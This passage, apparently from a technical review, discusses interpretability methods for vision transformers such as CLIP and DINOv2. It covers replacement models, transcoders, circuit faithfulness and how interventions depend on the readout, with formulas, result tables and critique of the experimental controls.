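Changing one feature leaves the rest of the computation unexplained. A replacement model uses sparse features in place of part of the network, so researchers can trace a path from the image to the answer. Such a path, or a small set of connected paths, is called a circuit. A circuit is evidence about the original network only to the extent that the replacement model behaves like it.

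*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains an SAE on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on class labels. It scores the link from a feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ by attribution patching, which estimates the result of an intervention from gradients:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the class score (relative to the average class) and $u'$ is the feature's median value. For example, a graffiti feature might have a strength of 5 and a median of 1. If each unit of it raises a later feature by 0.5, and each unit of that later feature raises the "freight car" score by 2, the link scores $2\times0.5\times4=4$. The estimate is exact only if the network responds linearly as the feature moves between its median and its actual value.

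The circuit $C$ keeps the most important features in each layer. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's score that it recovers, counting from an empty circuit:

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full})-m(\varnothing)}$$

The table shows this share as a percentage, measured on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged over circuits of different sizes. The method in the last row corrects the noisy gradients of vision transformers.

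| Circuit made of | Class-label transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The best circuits preserve most of the class score, though they preserve less of it for the two foundation encoders. The 85% for DINOv2 is a share of the class score, not of accuracy. The reverse test, removing the circuit from the full model, is less informative because removing random features also destroyed 78 to 90% of the score, compared with over 99% for the chosen features.

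The same method helped remove misleading cues in seven ImageNet classes. Ablating one feature per class, such as graffiti for freight cars, improved the separation between images of the object and images of only the cue from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect) and hardly changed accuracy. The test used the class-label transformer, so it doesn't show that CLIP or DINOv2 uses the same cues.

### Transcoders in place of the MLPs

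The residual replacement model skips over the attention and MLP layers that connect its features. A transcoder imitates one of those parts. It receives an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a few active features. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a version in which the features $z_i$ of every layer up to $j$ help to predict the output of MLP $j$:

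$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_iD^{\,i\to j}$$

They trained it on CLIP with 128 active features per token, then replaced the real MLPs with its predictions, so that any error carried forward to the next layer. The table shows zero-shot accuracy (%) for a Base model with 32 × 32 pixel patches.

| Test set | Original | Summary token, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
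| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 68.9 |

The full replacement loses 4 to 12 points. With smaller patches, the loss on ImageNet-100 was 3.4 points. Attention stayed original throughout.

The apparently complete success in the second column may only mean that the test is easy. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing the MLPs' direct contributions to CLIP's summary token with averages lowered the Large model's score by only about a point. Replacing the summary token's MLP outputs with constants would show how much the transcoder has to get right.

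Chatzoudis and colleagues also removed parts of the sum for the last MLP. On ImageNet-100, dropping the most important source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four gave 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, the two changes had similar effects, lowering accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7% and 60.0%, respectively. The division into source layers is part of the transcoder's design. The real last MLP computes its output only from its own input, so a large contribution from layer 2 means that layer 2's features help predict that output, not that the MLP uses layer 2 directly.

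### Circuits for abstract concepts

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose that an encoder connects an icon of a flaming red face with the word "angry" through concrete things such as fire and faces. They trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer of a Base-size CLIP model and of DINOv2, with 1,024 active features instead of 128. When transcoders replaced all twelve MLPs, the output vectors had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.923 for CLIP and 0.968 for DINOv2. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. This replacement is more faithful than the one above, but its circuits are harder to follow because eight times as many features are active.

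Colour and shape features dominated the circuits traced backwards from the concept's score, and the share of object features grew with depth. For icons that spelled out the word, CLIP also had paths ending in text features, and these were much weaker in DINOv2.

One experiment tested CLIP's circuits by adding random noise to the features on the most important paths. At the highest noise level, disturbing a tenth of the circuit's measured flow raised the loss for the right word by 1.45, and disturbing nine tenths raised it by 3.40, which means the word's probability fell by factors of about 4 and 30. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by less than 0.006. Some of that difference may arise because about 95% of features are inactive on any image, so a random control set probably contains mostly inactive ones. A stricter control would use features outside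 the circuit that are about as active as those inside it.

The opposite experiment kept only the circuit, and the score collapsed, as it did with a random circuit of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of outside features brought back half of the score, and 4% brought back 98%. Restoring outside features never helped much when the circuit was random. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary but not sufficient, and call the extra features a small complement. But if the 4% is of all 589,824 features, it amounts to about 23,600, compared with 162 in an average circuit, and would include most of the features that are active at all.

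DINOv2 has no text encoder, so Ding and colleagues had to construct a score for "angry" before they could trace a circuit. One version was the similarity between an icon's vector and the average vector of other "angry" icons. A circuit traced from that score describes how DINOv2 produces vectors that this particular reader scores as angry.

### The same change under two readouts

None of these experiments separates what the network encodes from how a reader weighs it. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, does this by holding the encoded change fixed and varying the readout. If an edit to the image changes the hidden units by $\delta$, and the reader's score has gradient $\ell$ with respect to those units, the edit changes the score by approximately

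$$\tau=\ell\cdot\delta=\sum_k\ell_k\delta_k$$

The same unit can reduce an edit's effect on one reader and add to it on another. If an edit changes two units by 3 and 2, the output of a reader with weights $(1,-1)$ changes by $3-2=1$, and the output of a reader with weights $(1,1)$ changes by $3+2=5$. If we weaken the second unit's response by a tenth, to 1.8, the effect on the first reader grows to 1.2 and the effect on the second shrinks to 4.8.

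Shu tested this by changing background textures in photographs given to a Base-size transformer trained on ImageNet, and measured two margins (differences between class scores) in the same run of the network. Shu used one set of images to choose two groups of 384 units, then weakened their responses by 10% on 264 new images. The figures are changes in the average size of the texture edit's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a unit of class score.

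| Weakened group | First margin | Second margin |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group 2 | −7.64 | +40.50 |

The same intervention on the same units has opposite effects on the two readouts. The effects are tiny, at most 0.0004 of a unit, so the experiment shows that opposite effects are possible but not that they matter much for this model's answers. In this transformer, random changes cancelled about as much as texture changes, so the cancellation isn't a special way of handling backgrounds.

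Shu also found recognisable traces of an edit in each of four separate blocks of units. Because the blocks carry overlapping information, ablating one could leave a reader unaffected even if the reader normally uses that block.

The vision models Shu names are classifiers, including ResNet-50 and Swin-T. The paper's other experiments use the language models Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, which are foundation models but not vision encoders. Applying the result to CLIP or DINOv2 is therefore an extrapolation, though the arithmetic of weights and changes applies to any linear head.

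### What a causal test settles

A well-controlled intervention can show whether a reader uses a feature, which a probe can't, but only for the reader and kind of image tested. For instance, the result for typographic attacks is good evidence about CLIP's zero-shot classifier, but not about whether a language model that receives CLIP's patch tokens relies on the same features.

A test of what a reader uses must also keep that reader fixed, because a retrained reader can learn to use whatever information remains. Ro and colleagues trained new probes after removing features, and Li and colleagues retrained their segmentation heads after shuffling object information, so their scores measure what was still readable rather than what the original readers used.

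I think the strongest claim we can make about an encoder by itself concerns its later layers, because they are the same for every user. Someone still has to decide which changes in the output count. Li and colleagues used DINO's own training loss as one measure, which is less arbitrary than a head chosen afterwards. CLIP also has a natural measure, because it was trained with a text encoder that users still rely on. Users of DINOv2 discard its projection head and attach their own readers, so its training loss is a weaker guide to what those readers will use.

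Dependence on the reader is a minor problem for someone with a particular application, because they can intervene on the encoder with their own head attached. To support a general claim, researchers could apply the same intervention under several frozen readers, such as a zero-shot classifier, a depth head, a segmentation head and a language model, and report each result separately. If the intervention changed every reader's output, it would be more likely that another reader uses the feature too. If it changed none of their outputs, a reader for some other task might still use the feature.
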